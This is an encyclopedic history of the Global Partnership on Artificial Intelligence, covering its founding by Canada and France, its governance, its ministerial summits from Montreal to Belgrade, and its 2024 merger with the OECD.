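# The ministerial summits of the Global Partnership on AI

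## How the partnership began and how its summits work

The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) is a group of governments that works with outside experts on the responsible development and use of AI. Fourteen countries and the European Union founded it in June 2020, two years after Canada and France first proposed something like it. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based body of 38 mostly rich democracies, hosts the secretariat. In July 2024 the partnership merged with the OECD's own work on AI. GPAI's ministers held five summits between 2020 and 2024, in Montreal (online), Paris, Tokyo, New Delhi and Belgrade.

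### From study group to partnership

The idea for the partnership came out of the G7, a group of seven large, rich democracies whose presidency rotates every year. Canada held the presidency in 2018 and France in 2019, and the two countries used their terms to start the partnership, according to a later joint declaration by the Government of Canada and France. On 7 June 2018, just before that year's G7 summit, they called for an "international study group" on AI. The Government of Canada's *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) outlined a body in which government experts would work with scientists, business people and civil society. It would have a small permanent structure and the freedom to work independently. A task force would report by the end of the year on how to set it up.

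By December the study group had become an International Panel on AI. *Canada and France plan an international panel for ethical AI* (McIntyre, 2018) reported that Justin Trudeau, Canada's prime minister, and Mounir Mahjoubi, France's secretary of state for digital affairs, announced it at a G7 conference in Montreal. According to Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024), the Panel was modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research for governments. The commentary is useful on motives but dates both G7 presidencies a year too early. The Prime Minister of Canada published a broad mandate, under which the Panel would follow the science, economics, human rights, geopolitics and cultural diversity, and look for gaps in the work of the G7, the G20, the OECD and the United Nations. The mandate gave the Panel slightly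 less independence than the June proposal, since it would now write its reports "at the request of its members".

Canada drafted a founding text, the Government of Canada's *Declaration of the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The May draft would have committed participants to ten shared values, including openness of AI systems and the closing of digital divides, and to a review of the arrangement within three years of its launch. The other G7 countries had not joined the Panel. Cédric O, who had taken over France's digital portfolio, said in a French government press release that France was working hard with Canada "to onboard other countries, especially within the G7".

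The G7 leaders met in Biarritz, France, in August 2019, with Australia, Chile, India and South Africa as guests. In the G7's *Biarritz Strategy for an Open, Free and Secure Digital Transformation* (2019), dated 26 August, they wrote only that they "acknowledge" a Global Partnership on AI, which they described as a Canadian and French proposal and listed alongside similar projects. Byrd (2020), in *2019 G7 Biarritz Summit Final Compliance Report*, credited Trudeau and Emmanuel Macron, the French president, with establishing the partnership that same day. This overstates what happened, because nobody joined the partnership in Biarritz.

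The Trump administration was the obstacle. *US joins G7 artificial intelligence group to counter China*, an Associated Press report in the Daily Excelsior, called it the "lone holdout" among the G7's leaders. The administration objected that too much focus on regulation would hamper American innovation, according to Global Government Forum's *US abandons boycott of global AI partnership*. Its concern had some basis if Brookings is right that Canada and France saw the Panel as a check on the free-wheeling American approach.

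Canada and France went ahead without the United States. On 6 September 2019 Canada and Quebec announced a centre of expertise in Montreal. Byrd reports that the federal government promised it C$10 million over five years and Quebec another C$5 million. In October Macron announced a matching centre in Paris and a secretariat at the OECD, according to the French Chamber of Commerce in Singapore's *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*.

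The United States joined on 28 May 2020, at an online meeting of G7 science and technology ministers. A White House summary republished by IEEE-USA lists the launch of GPAI among the ministers' intentions, with recovery from COVID-19 as an early focus. The South China Morning Post's *US will join G7 artificial intelligence pact* reports that Michael Kratsios, the US chief technology officer, conceded that the administration was generally sceptical of multilateral agreements but called this one important as a check on China's approach to AI. Brookings adds that the United States also wanted to shape the new body from inside, and credits the Americans with proposing the OECD's principles on AI as its foundation. Those principles replaced the ten values in the Canadian draft.

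The Biarritz text already used the new name nine months before the United States joined, so American entry cannot have caused the change. Brookings also attributes the change to American entry, on the grounds that the Trump administration did not want a "panel" that recalled the IPCC and climate change. Canada and France may still have dropped the word to avoid that association, in the hope of persuading the United States to join.

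The founding members announced the partnership on 15 June 2020 in GPAI's *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), although some news reports give 28 May as the launch date. The founders were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Mexico, New Zealand, South Korea, Singapore, Slovenia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. According to two footnotes in the statement, the EU's formal accession was still under way and the OECD secretariat was not yet in place.

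### Who could decide what

The founders set up separate bodies for governments and experts, with a committee between them. Ministers revised the rules at the Tokyo summit. GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022), the revised text, gives the fullest account of them, and GPAI's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2021) describes the earlier arrangement.

The Council represented governments and had the final say. Under the 2022 rules, ministers or their deputies met once a year, and officials met three times a year as an Executive Council. The ministers admitted new members, approved the themes for the coming year, approved new support centres and issued public statements. Their officials handled the budget, appointed the experts and approved the annual work plan. The Council voted only if a member objected, and a decision then required a two-thirds majority.

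The experts formed the Multistakeholder Experts Group (MEG), with 100 to 150 people in 2021 from science, industry, civil society, trade unions, international organisations and governments. They sat as individuals for three-year terms. Governments nominated most of them; in 2021 the partnership took 15 self-nominated experts for the first time. The work was unpaid, at roughly six to eight hours a month, and went on in four working groups:

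- responsible AI, with a subgroup on the pandemic
- data governance
- the future of work
- innovation and commercialisation

The Steering Committee sat between the two sides, and in 2021 it had five seats for governments and six for non-government members. ActuIA, a French AI news site, listed the first five states elected: Canada, France, Italy, Japan and the United States, all G7 members.

Each side also had its own staff. The OECD secretariat served the Council and the Steering Committee, and the rules kept it out of the "technical or substantive aspects" of the experts' work. The experts relied on the two centres of expertise, which GPAI later renamed Expert Support Centres. The Montreal centre, CEIMIA, supported the groups on responsible AI and data governance. Inria, France's national institute for computer science, ran the Paris centre, which supported the other two groups. The secretariat's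 budget did not fund the centres, so practical support for all four groups came from institutes that Canada and France had set up. Critics later singled out this arrangement. A third centre opened later at NICT, a research institute in Tokyo.

A working group proposed each project, the Steering Committee fitted it into a draft work plan, and the Executive Council approved the plan. The experts then wrote the report largely independently and took sole responsibility for it. Every publication carried a disclaimer that the opinions were not those of the OECD or its members. Finally, ministers would "welcome" and discuss the result. Governments therefore controlled what the experts worked on but had no duty to act on their reports.

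The 2022 revision shifted some power to governments. Before it, the Steering Committee, which had a non-government majority, set up working groups and assessed countries that wanted to join. Afterwards, the Executive Council did both. The committee could only advise or propose, and governments held six of its twelve seats. The declaration that ministers adopted in Tokyo (GPAI, 2022) presented the revision as a way to strengthen the dialogue between members and experts. It may have done so, since experts gained new ways to show governments their drafts and discuss projects with them.

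No GPAI decision was legally binding on members. Under the GPAI terms of reference, membership and participation "do not entail any legally binding rights or obligations". The terms also limited the partnership to the application of AI, leaving high-level norms and policy to others, and excluded national defence. A member could leave by sending a letter. The heaviest penalty was expulsion, which required a review of whether the member still acted on the shared values and then a two-thirds vote of ministers. Governments also treated the summit declarations as non-binding. In the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2024), for example, EU member states approved the Belgrade text under the heading "Approval of non-binding instruments".

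### What happens at a summit

The rules required two meetings: a plenary of the MEG and a session of the ministerial Council. Member governments could sit in on the expert plenary as observers. (The GPAI Plenary that has met since 2024 is something else, a working-level meeting of governments.)

Hosts added public sessions around this core. ActuIA reported that the Paris programme included open presentations of the year's project results and extra sessions on future trends that France organised. In Tokyo, the working groups presented their results at the experts' meeting, and Japanese and foreign organisations held side events that drew many participants, according to *Results of GPAI Summit 2022* (2022) from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

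The ministers' own session could be much more private. In Belgrade, it was open only to ministers or heads of delegation, each with one companion, and was followed by a formal lunch, according to the OECD's *GPAI Ministerial Council and Adoption of the Declaration* (2024). The session lasted two and a half hours, according to the official record (GPAI, 2025), and some delegations joined by video. With around forty delegations present, there was little time to bargain, and the declaration had already been drafted.

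Three members shared the chair in staggered one-year terms. Each year the Council elected an incoming chair by simple majority. That country proposed themes for the following year, then became lead chair, running the Council and normally hosting the summit. It stayed on for another year as outgoing chair. India, for example, won election in November 2022 with more than two-thirds of first-preference votes, according to Digital India's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence*, and was to serve as incoming chair in 2023, lead chair in 2024 and outgoing chair in 2025.

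In practice, the chair changed hands at the summit, so the host was usually the country taking over. At the opening in Paris, Canada's minister "formally passed the torch" to France, according to the Government of Canada's *Minister Champagne attends the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Paris Summit* (2021). India was still incoming chair when it hosted the New Delhi summit in December 2023, so GPAI's *2023 Ministerial Declaration* (2023) names Japan as lead chair for that year. Members had elected Serbia, the host of the Belgrade summit, as sole lead chair for 2024-25, as GPAI (2024) noted in its July declaration, but by December Serbia was sharing the post with the Slovak Republic.

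### How countries joined

To join GPAI, a country had to agree with the OECD AI Principles, a non-binding standard for trustworthy AI that the OECD adopted in May 2019. The standard contains five principles for anyone who builds or runs AI systems (inclusive growth, human-centred values and fairness, transparency, robustness and safety, and accountability) and five recommendations to governments, on matters such as research funding and preparing workers for change. Countries that already adhered to the OECD text only had to confirm it. Others could endorse a word-for-word copy in the annex to GPAI's terms of reference, so a government could join without signing up to an OECD instrument.

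To join, an applicant sent a letter of intent from a minister or ambassador. GPAI then weighed the applicant's commitment to the shared values, its record of promoting responsible AI and the strength of its experts, and the Council decided by a two-thirds vote. Al-Monitor's *Israel joins international artificial intelligence group* (2021) reported that the Council turned down four applicants at the Paris summit, at least for the time being. Since the merger, admission has required the consensus of all members.

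| Summit | Date | Chair taking over | Members afterwards | Newly admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal (online) | 3-4 December 2020 | Canada (first chair) | 18 countries and the EU | Brazil, Netherlands, Poland, Spain |
| Paris | 11-12 November 2021 | France, from Canada | 24 countries and the EU | Belgium, Czech Republic, Denmark, Ireland, Israel, Sweden |
| Tokyo | 21-22 November 2022 | Japan, from France | 28 countries and the EU | Argentina, Senegal, Serbia, Türkiye |
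| New Delhi | 12-14 December 2023 | India, from Japan | 28 countries and the EU | None |
| Belgrade | 3-4 December 2024 | Serbia and the Slovak Republic, from India | 44 countries and the EU | None at the summit; 16 OECD countries through the July 2024 merger |

The Montreal admission comes from the Polish government's announcement, *Poland joins the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence*, and the Tokyo admission from the Tokyo declaration. The Paris row is less certain, but six newcomers is a better figure than Al-Monitor's five (Israel and four others). The list of 25 members in the OECD's *The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI)* has six names that were not among the earlier 19, and nobody seems to have joined in between, since the Canadian government counted 18 countries and the EU at the Paris summit.

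The New Delhi declaration contains no welcome to new members, and GPAI's *Community* page still listed 29 partners in 2024. Sixteen countries then joined together through the merger because they belonged to the OECD: Austria, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Estonia, Finland, Greece, Hungary, Iceland, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Norway, Portugal, the Slovak Republic and Switzerland. All the growth between the Tokyo and Belgrade summits therefore came from the merger.

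Published membership totals differ in whether they include the EU. Until the merger the EU counted as a member, so the 15 founders were 14 countries and the EU, and the later totals of 19, 25 and 29 also include it. The Prime Minister's Office of India wrote of "29 member-countries" in 2023, but one of the 29 was the EU. Since the merger, totals have usually counted only countries. The total of 44 at Belgrade excludes the EU and would have been 45 under the earlier method. The total of 46 in the OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* also excludes the EU, but includes two countries that joined after Belgrade.

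## Montreal, Paris and Tokyo: the first three summits, 2020 to 2022

### Montreal, 3-4 December 2020

GPAI was less than six months old when Canada held the first summit, online because of the pandemic. CEIMIA, the Montreal support centre, organised it. More than 200 experts took part, along with 14 "ministerial-level participants" from nine countries, according to Canadian Manufacturing's *Canada concludes plenary of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2020). GPAI had 14 member countries at the time, so at least five sent nobody at that level.

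Canada wanted to show that the partnership could work. In *Remarks by Prime Minister of Canada Justin Trudeau* (2020), Trudeau admitted that in 2018 its founders "weren't certain we would be able to pull together something real". His main example of useful AI was BlueDot, a Toronto company that had used it to detect and track the early spread of COVID-19. CFJC Today's *Trudeau stresses digital tech's potential — and dangers — at global AI summit* (2020) led with a warning about unbridled technology, but most of the speech was optimistic.

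Macron (2020), in *Remarks by President of France Emmanuel Macron*, was more specific about harm, naming mass surveillance, discrimination, cybercrime and disinformation. He told the experts that their work on biased algorithms and misused data would help prevent such harms. He called innovation and trust inseparable and said progress on both would sometimes require regulation.

Joanna Shields, who chaired the experts' group, opened its plenary on the second day. She had worked for Google, AOL and Facebook and had been Britain's minister for internet safety. In *Why This Matters*, Shields (2020) argued that the technology industry had built its platforms without planning for misuse, and that AI needed rules and standards from the start. She also wanted governments and experts to use AI to repair a "broken drug development system". That was the business of BenevolentAI, the company she then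 ran.

Ministers first met as the Council on 4 December, and little is known about what they decided. *Minister Pisano participated in the first international meeting of GPAI* (2020), from Italy's Ministry for Technological Innovation and Digitization, reports that they gave the working groups their "first operational guidelines", but describes these only as a way to make AI improve lives and promote growth. Paola Pisano, the Italian minister, pressed for countries to share more data on health and logistics.

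The Council also admitted UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, as an observer, a status only the OECD had held until then. UNESCO's Gabriela Ramos asked members to coordinate with the recommendation on AI ethics that UNESCO was drafting, and offered to help recruit African countries, according to India Education Diary's *UNESCO joins Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence as observer*. GPAI admitted its first African member, Senegal, two years later.

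The summit's main documents were reports that the experts had written in about four months. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of machine learning, and Raja Chatila, a French robotics researcher, led the group on responsible AI. It had 30 members, nearly two thirds of them academics. The group hired a consultancy, The Future Society, and gave it eight weeks to review existing projects around the world. The consultants identified 30 promising ones, according to GPAI's *Responsible Development, Use and Governance of AI Working Group Report* (2020). The group then planned five committees, on drug discovery, climate change, education, social media and governance.

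The pandemic subgroup hired the same consultancy to find out what was holding back AI tools against COVID-19. GPAI's *AI & Pandemic Response Sub-Working Group Report* (2020) describes three kinds of obstacle:

- Privacy rules differed from country to country, and developers were often unsure how thoroughly they had to disguise patients' identities.
- Data were scarce and unrepresentative. Tools for reading chest scans, for example, relied mostly on American and European patients.
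- People did not trust the tools. COVI, a Canadian contact-tracing app, ran into public suspicion, and a Mexican team could not persuade local hospitals that its scanning tool would save doctors work.

The consultants made four main recommendations, with 17 smaller ones attached. The subgroup polled its 21 members on them, and 13 replied. Based on their answers, it chose three priorities: a global framework for health data, public education about tools such as contact-tracing apps, and direct help for projects that could bring quick relief.

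The other three groups had made less progress. GPAI's *Data Governance Working Group Report* (2020) sets out a framework of technical, legal and institutional approaches, including data trusts, which manage data on behalf of other people. The group had also commissioned a study on the role of data in AI, but it was not ready in time. According to GPAI's *Future of Work Working Group Report* (2020), the experts on work had begun to collect real cases of AI in the workplace. In GPAI's *Innovation & Commercialization Working Group Report* (2020), the business experts acknowledged that they had "not yet detailed the methods and solutions precisely enough", had barely touched on data monopolies and had put off intellectual property until 2021. The Montreal summit produced plans and surveys, but the projects had not yet started.

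### Paris, 11-12 November 2021

Much of the Paris agenda dated from Canada's year as chair. In June 2021 the Council chose climate change, health and human rights, including gender equality, as its priorities. The Government of Canada's release *Minister Champagne presents Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence priorities for 2021*, mistakenly dated 2020, lists them.

France added public sessions on Earth observation, the UN's development goals, the regulation of AI and, with Inria's Chilean branch, AI in Latin America, ActuIA reported. Macron took up regulation at the opening, asking the experts to "be a beacon" for governments and promising that "it will then be up to us to decide on collective rules". GPAI itself had no power to make binding rules.

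Canada's minister urged the other members to use the experts' proposals, according to the Government of Canada. The experts had more to offer than a year earlier. Digital Watch's *2nd GPAI Summit* announced reports on ten topics from the 2021 work plan. One set of recommendations dealt with AI and climate change, and another with using AI to find drugs that the market neglects. The working group on the future of work had 34 experts by then and was running two projects, according to the OECD's *Future of Work Working Group Report November 2021* (2025).

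The most unusual proposal was that social media companies study how their recommender systems, the programs that choose which posts a user sees, affect users' attitudes. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether these systems push people towards harmful material, so the experts wanted the companies to publish the results, without exposing personal data or trade secrets. They began with terrorist and violent extremist content because governments and companies were already cooperating against it through an international initiative, the Christchurch Call. A year later the experts reported success in getting pilot projects going there, but they were still lobbying for the studies themselves, which depended on companies that did not belong to GPAI.

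Ministers do not seem to have adopted a joint text in Paris. No declaration has been found in English or French, and Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications called the Tokyo declaration the "first Ministers' Declaration", which would mean that Montreal had none either. So there is no collective record of which recommendations ministers accepted at the first two summits, or of what they thought of Macron's promise.

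### Tokyo, 21-22 November 2022

Japan took the chair with the aim of building a "resilient society" through AI. It also had a commercial interest in GPAI. Its economy ministry commissioned a study, InfoCom Research's *GPAI（Global Partnership on AI）関連調査 最終報告書* (2023), because it thought international meetings were likely to produce de facto standards for AI that would affect Japanese companies. InfoCom singled out GPAI because the partnership's arguments had become more precise and its reports more substantial.

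All 24 member countries and the EU took part in the ministerial session, with a Japanese parliamentary vice-minister, Ayano Kunimitsu, in the chair. The declaration they adopted there has 13 points. In it, the ministers of GPAI:

1. introduce themselves and the meeting
2. reaffirm the OECD AI Principles
3. commit themselves to human-centred values and democracy
4. oppose "unlawful and irresponsible use" of AI and other technologies that conflicts with their shared values
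5. praise the progress made under France, naming data trusts, pandemic response and climate change
6. welcome the four new members
7. welcome the revised terms of reference, and encourage members to help pay for the secretariat and a proposed common fund for projects
8. welcome the experts' annual report and "take note of" their recommendations
9. welcome the support of the OECD and UNESCO, and describe a new OECD working party on AI governance as a complement to GPAI's projects
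10. reaffirm cooperation with science, industry, civil society and trade unions
11. look forward to the 2023 projects and encourage members to work closely with the experts
12. invite other countries to cooperate, and support closer contact with other international forums
13. welcome India as incoming chair and support Japan's plans for 2023

Only the fourth point opposes any use of AI, and it gives no examples. Any government could agree to it, since none would defend unlawful use. The tasks for GPAI have no deadlines or budgets and are mostly about running the partnership: finding money, carrying out the work plan and bringing governments and experts closer together. The declaration contains no common framework on data governance, safety and trust to protect users, although India's minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, called for one during the summit, according to the Deccan Herald's *India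 calls for global framework to prevent user harm from Artificial Intelligence*.

The experts wanted governments to do more. Their report for Tokyo, GPAI's *Multistakeholder Experts Group Plenary Annual Report*, brings together the work of all four groups, and Shields hoped it would become a yearly publication. It makes 12 recommendations to member governments, chiefly that each should choose projects from the 2023 plan, then join their steering groups or help put the results into practice.

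| Subject | What the experts recommended | What ministers declared |
|---|---|---|
| Joint projects | Governments should consider adopting particular projects | Members should work closely with the experts |
| UN development goals | Prize contests for responsible AI; tools to measure AI's effect on the goals | No mention of the goals |
| Data | Investment in institutions that share data; wider legal rights over data; trials of privacy technology | Praise for the work on data trusts |
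| Work | A say for workers when employers introduce AI; better public information; international exchange | General support for cooperation with unions |
| Regulation | Governments should consider either formal rules or industry guidelines | No proposal |
| Business and skills | Help for small firms to adopt AI; broader training | No proposal |

Ministers and experts agreed to work together more closely, but the ministers only "took note of" the specific proposals, which in diplomatic language means acknowledging them without agreeing to them.

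Most of the experts' recommendations ask governments only to "consider" something, and on regulation the experts did not choose between law and voluntary guidelines. They were more concrete in proposing prize contests, with a suggested minimum of about 250,000 (in an unstated currency) for selected projects, and in demanding that employers consult workers about AI systems. The report appears to have been written in haste, since the introduction to the group on work is a copy of the one for responsible AI, including the number of experts.

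### One project from proposal to use: AI and climate change

The climate project shows how expert work could reach ministers. It began in November 2020, when the co-chairs of the responsible AI group asked members which of five possible committees they wanted to join. The climate committee was to look for ways to use AI against climate change and to reduce AI's own environmental damage. The group presented the idea in Montreal.

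Seven months later the Council made climate change one of its priorities. The experts had proposed the subject first, but they may not have persuaded the Council, since Trudeau, Shields and Ramos had also raised it in Montreal.

In 2021 the experts wrote an action plan for governments. They showed a draft at COP26, the UN climate conference in Glasgow, and GPAI published the final version that November as *Climate change and AI: Recommendations for government action*. It was among the results presented at the Paris summit.

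The next stage was to put some of the recommendations into practice. According to the OECD's *Responsible AI Working Group Report*, the group's projects followed a three-year pattern: define the problem in 2021, study it in more depth in 2022, and find partners and practical uses in 2023. By the Tokyo summit, the climate team had worked with the OECD on a report about measuring the environmental impact of AI computing. It had also written a report on biodiversity and the first of four industry guides, which covered electricity.

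Britain provided the clearest case of a government acting on the plan. Its business and energy department worked with the Centre for AI and Climate, a non-profit organisation, to build a catalogue of data for developers working on cutting emissions. The catalogue was the plan's first recommendation. GPAI's annual report calls the British funding "significant" but gives no figure. It also says that several members had promised money, but names no other country. The report mentions a planned transport project with the city of Toulouse.

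At the Tokyo summit, ministers then praised the climate work in two words of a longer sentence. Britain was already paying for the catalogue, so the project owed its practical result to one interested government department rather than to the declaration. It is unclear how much developers went on to use the catalogue.

The pandemic project, which ministers praised in the same sentence, changed direction. Two of its three priorities from 2020 were a health-data framework and public education about contact-tracing apps, but the 2022 report lists neither among the project's achievements. The experts had instead completed their catalogue of AI tools and begun to work with five teams on models of how a pandemic spreads and how public-health measures affect it. They were still publishing case studies of such models in November 2024, according to the OECD's *Working Group on Responsible AI*. The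 project continued after the emergency ended, and its later work was about preparing for the next pandemic.

### Language models, eight days before ChatGPT

The Tokyo summit ended on 22 November 2022, eight days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The ministers' declaration does not mention language models, which soon dominated international discussion of AI, or any other kind of generative AI.

The experts had anticipated the issue in their annual report, where they discussed "Foundational Models", large systems, such as language models, that developers train on huge amounts of data and can adapt to many tasks. They found the systems impressive but opaque and "weakly controllable", and warned that people could use them for fraud and disinformation. They added that most of the research took place inside companies, because few others could afford the computing power, and that the models raised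 unsettled questions about liability and intellectual property. These points all became familiar in the following year's debate. The experts' contacts with industry may have contributed to the warning. GPAI's report for Montreal shows that the responsible AI group in 2020 had included Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, and Pushmeet Kohli of DeepMind.

The experts also thought ordinary legislation would be too slow. They noted that the EU's data protection law took more than six years from proposal to application, and that in a similar period AI had gone from narrow, repetitive tasks to writing code and winning art competitions. In response, they planned a project for 2023 on regulatory sandboxes, schemes in which companies try out new products under a regulator's supervision.

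The experts listed foundation models as a subject for their own future work, but none of their 12 recommendations to governments mentioned them. Ministers in Tokyo therefore had no proposal on language models to consider.

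## New Delhi and Belgrade: the merger with the OECD, 2023 to 2024

### New Delhi, 12-14 December 2023

In the year after the Tokyo summit, heads of government took up generative AI. In October 2023 the G7's leaders welcomed guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, both drawn up under the G7's Hiroshima AI Process. Britain held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November. GPAI's ministers met in New Delhi six weeks later, and India made the meeting a large public event. About 3,000 people took part, according to the Government of Slovenia's *Slovenia at Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Summit in India*, and the programme included an AI expo, a research symposium and an award for AI "gamechangers".

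Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, opened the summit by calling for a global framework on the ethical use of AI that would also cover testing of high-risk and frontier systems. He wanted countries to complete it "within a given time limit", according to the Indian Prime Minister's Office. He also raised the idea of a software watermark for AI-generated material and of an audit that would grade AI tools red, yellow or green by their capabilities.

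Ministers adopted a declaration the next day. Jain (2023) reported in *GPAI adopts New Delhi declaration on artificial intelligence* that all 29 members agreed to it after a four-hour discussion. The declaration contains no global framework, watermark or audit scheme. India had also asked for a common framework in Tokyo and did not get one there either.

GPAI's declaration was still stronger than the one from Tokyo. Ministers mentioned generative AI for the first time and listed specific worries, including disinformation, unemployment and threats to human rights. They promised to advance safe AI in their own countries, "as appropriate" through regulations, policies or standards. They also promised to adopt relevant expert projects that suited national priorities, whereas in Tokyo they had only taken note of the experts' recommendations. Neither promise has a deadline, and "as appropriate"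 lets each government decide how much to do.

Two other passages reflect India's interests. Ministers made sustainable agriculture a new priority for GPAI and supported India's intention to promote projects that would give members fair access to computing power, data, software and test facilities. A side event had discussed how governments could pool such resources, according to the published agenda (GPAI, 2023), but no member promised to provide any in the declaration.

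The Council's most concrete decision that day was to approve a third Expert Support Centre, in Tokyo. Japan had proposed the centre to support research on putting the Hiroshima principles and code into practice, and to gather evidence for policy on generative AI. NICT's *Establishment of GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center* (2024) reports that on 1 December the G7's digital ministers welcomed projects supported by the "GPAI Tokyo Center", twelve days before GPAI's ministers agreed to create it. NICT opened the centre on 1 July 2024 under Yuko Harayama, a former deputy director of the OECD's science and technology directorate.

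One of the centre's first tasks was to support SAFE, a project on AI safety. Japan had founded an AI Safety Institute that February to work on safety assessment, and Harayama visited its director in July to discuss cooperation, according to NICT's *Exchange of views on future cooperation with Japan AISI* (2024).

In the New Delhi declaration, ministers committed to strengthening GPAI's "independent and unique identity". They wanted it to be a "nodal initiative", or hub, in global cooperation on AI, and they listed the OECD with the G7, the G20 and UN bodies as outside forums that GPAI should work with. GPAI's *Multistakeholder Expert Group Annual Report* (2023) also states that "GPAI is a separate entity from the OECD". Less than seven months after the declaration, ministers announced that GPAI and the OECD were merging their work on AI.

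### How the merger came about

The merger began with a failed negotiation over the secretariat. The OECD hosted the secretariat under a memorandum with Canada and France that was due to end in December 2023, according to a concept note dated 26 June 2024 (GPAI, 2024). Members spent part of 2023 negotiating a new memorandum but did not reach agreement, for reasons the note does not give. They instead supported a six-month extension, to 30 June 2024, to give themselves time to settle on a permanent arrangement.

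At the New Delhi summit, the Executive Council and the ministers welcomed the chair's proposal for a small working group on GPAI's future structure. So when the ministers pledged to strengthen GPAI's independent identity, they already knew that its secretariat had no long-term home. Their declaration mentions neither the failed talks nor the working group.

Eighteen members joined the group at first, and it met five times between January and May 2024. On 7 March it put two options to the Executive Council:

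1. GPAI would keep its governance structure but move its secretariat out of the OECD.
2. GPAI and the OECD would create a joint body under the GPAI name.

GPAI could no longer remain separate while the OECD hosted its secretariat. The first option would have left members less than four months to find a new host, which probably made the second more attractive. The Executive Council chose the second option the same day. It asked the working group to refine the plan around four priorities, which did not include independence: retaining GPAI's "identity and brand", including a broad range of countries, serving the members, and making it easy to work with the experts and support centres.

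The Executive Council approved a detailed proposal on 4 June, on condition that the working group clarify the role of the support centres. One member, whom the note does not name, then asked for further assurances about equal treatment and control of the budget. The Council approved the final version on 26 June and sent it to ministers, who had until 28 June to comment, with silence counting as approval. The hosting arrangement expired on 30 June.

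India then hosted an extra meeting of the Council on 3 July, the first day of a two-day summit in New Delhi. NICT's *Participation in GPAI Mid-year Summit and Global IndiaAI Summit 2024* (2024) describes it as an ad hoc summit that India held "following the agreement" on integration. Jitin Prasada, an Indian minister of state, chaired the session, and the Press Information Bureau's *6th meeting of the GPAI Ministerial Council* (2024) reports that members reached consensus "after extensive discussions and deliberations". GPAI's co-chairs later credited the meeting with having "forged" the partnership (GPAI, 2026). The meeting made public a merger that officials had chosen four months earlier and whose terms they had settled the week before.

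The European Union had not finished its approval process when ministers made the announcement. The Austrian Parliament's *Information to the Council and request to endorse* (2024) dates the request for EU endorsement to 4 July, and the Council of the European Union recorded unanimous approval of the declaration and the concept note on 26 July.

The OECD and national governments described the result differently. The OECD (2024) announced that it and GPAI were "joining forces". Slovenia's government wrote in *GPAI and OECD promote international efforts for trustworthy AI* that GPAI "has merged with" the OECD, and the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources wrote that members had agreed "to integrate GPAI into the OECD structure". The Australian wording fits the concept note best.

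### What the merger changed

The concept note laid out four bodies, with a secretariat at the OECD to serve them all.

| Body | Who takes part | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Council | Ministers of all members, with senior outside stakeholders | Normally meets once a year, sets general direction, endorses the Plenary's decisions and adopts a declaration |
| Plenary | All member governments; support centres, business, unions and civil society as observers | Meets at least twice a year and approves the work programme, budget, reports and new members |
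| Steering Group | Some member governments, the support centres, co-chairs of expert groups and outside stakeholders | Meets roughly once a month to prepare proposals, but cannot take decisions |
| Expert community | Experts whom members nominate or the secretariat invites | Advises governments and works on projects |

The merged expert community brought together GPAI's Multistakeholder Experts Group and ONE AI, the OECD's network of AI experts. GPAI contributed four working groups and the OECD six, on subjects such as AI incidents and the climate effects of computing. Experts no longer had fixed terms. The three support centres received seats on the Steering Group and, according to the note, no new centres were planned for the time being.

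The merger also ended the experts' sole responsibility for GPAI's reports. Under the new procedure, the secretariat drafts an outline with the relevant experts and takes it to the Steering Group and then to the Plenary for comment. It develops the full text in consultation with the experts, and the Plenary must approve it before publication. Published reports carry the logos of both GPAI and the OECD. Under the earlier system, governments could easily ignore the experts' reports, which is harder to do with reports they have approved themselves. But the Plenary decides by consensus, so a single government can now hold up a report whose findings it dislikes.

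Under the separate "affiliated brand", experts and the support centres can still run projects outside the official work programme. These projects carry their own logo and colours so that readers do not mistake them for government-approved work. Before a project uses the brand, the secretariat must inform the members, who have three weeks to comment. The partnership's budget does not pay for such projects. In an early case, the Tokyo centre organised a workshop with the other two centres in May 2025. The ITU Association of Japan's *GPAI Tokyo Innovation Workshop 2025* (2025) calls it a "GPAI-associated project". The Tokyo centre has since changed its name too, as NICT's *Tokyo Centre of the GPAI Expert Community* shows.

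Consensus also replaced the two-thirds vote that the old Council could use to settle a dispute. Consensus protects small members and those outside the OECD, because nobody can outvote them, but it lets any of the 44 countries, or the EU, block a new member or a year's work programme.

Six of the 44 members were outside the OECD: Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. The concept note promised them an "equal footing", which it defined as no distinction between members in any aspect of the partnership's operation. Their citizens were also to become eligible for jobs in the secretariat. The promise was limited, however, because the partnership works under the OECD's rules of procedure. All the partnership's members approve its budget, but it then becomes part of the overall OECD budget, which the OECD's own members adopt.

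These six countries also became a smaller minority, because all the newcomers belonged to the OECD. In the July declaration, ministers nevertheless reaffirmed their "particular focus on low and middle-income countries" in the search for new members (GPAI, 2024).

Membership did become cheaper for them. The OECD's core budget, to which all OECD countries contribute, was to pay for most of the secretariat. Members that do not contribute to that budget would pay a yearly fee. The note proposed an initial fee of EUR 20,000, down from EUR 54,000 under the old arrangement. According to the note, the saving came from replacing two overlapping secretariats with one. GPAI also no longer needed the kind of hosting memorandum that members had failed to renew, because the OECD's financial rules applied.

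Canada, France and Japan continued to fund their own support centres, and the country chairing the Council was still expected to pay for its meeting, whether it was held at home or at the OECD in Paris. A poorer member could therefore afford to belong to GPAI more easily than to chair its Council, although the note allowed for voluntary contributions.

GPAI kept its name, its non-OECD members and its support centres, but gave up most of the independence pledged in December 2023. It no longer had its own rules of procedure or a budget separate from the OECD's. Ministers did not treat this as a reversal. In the July 2024 declaration announcing the merger, they also recalled their dedication to GPAI's "unique and independent identity".

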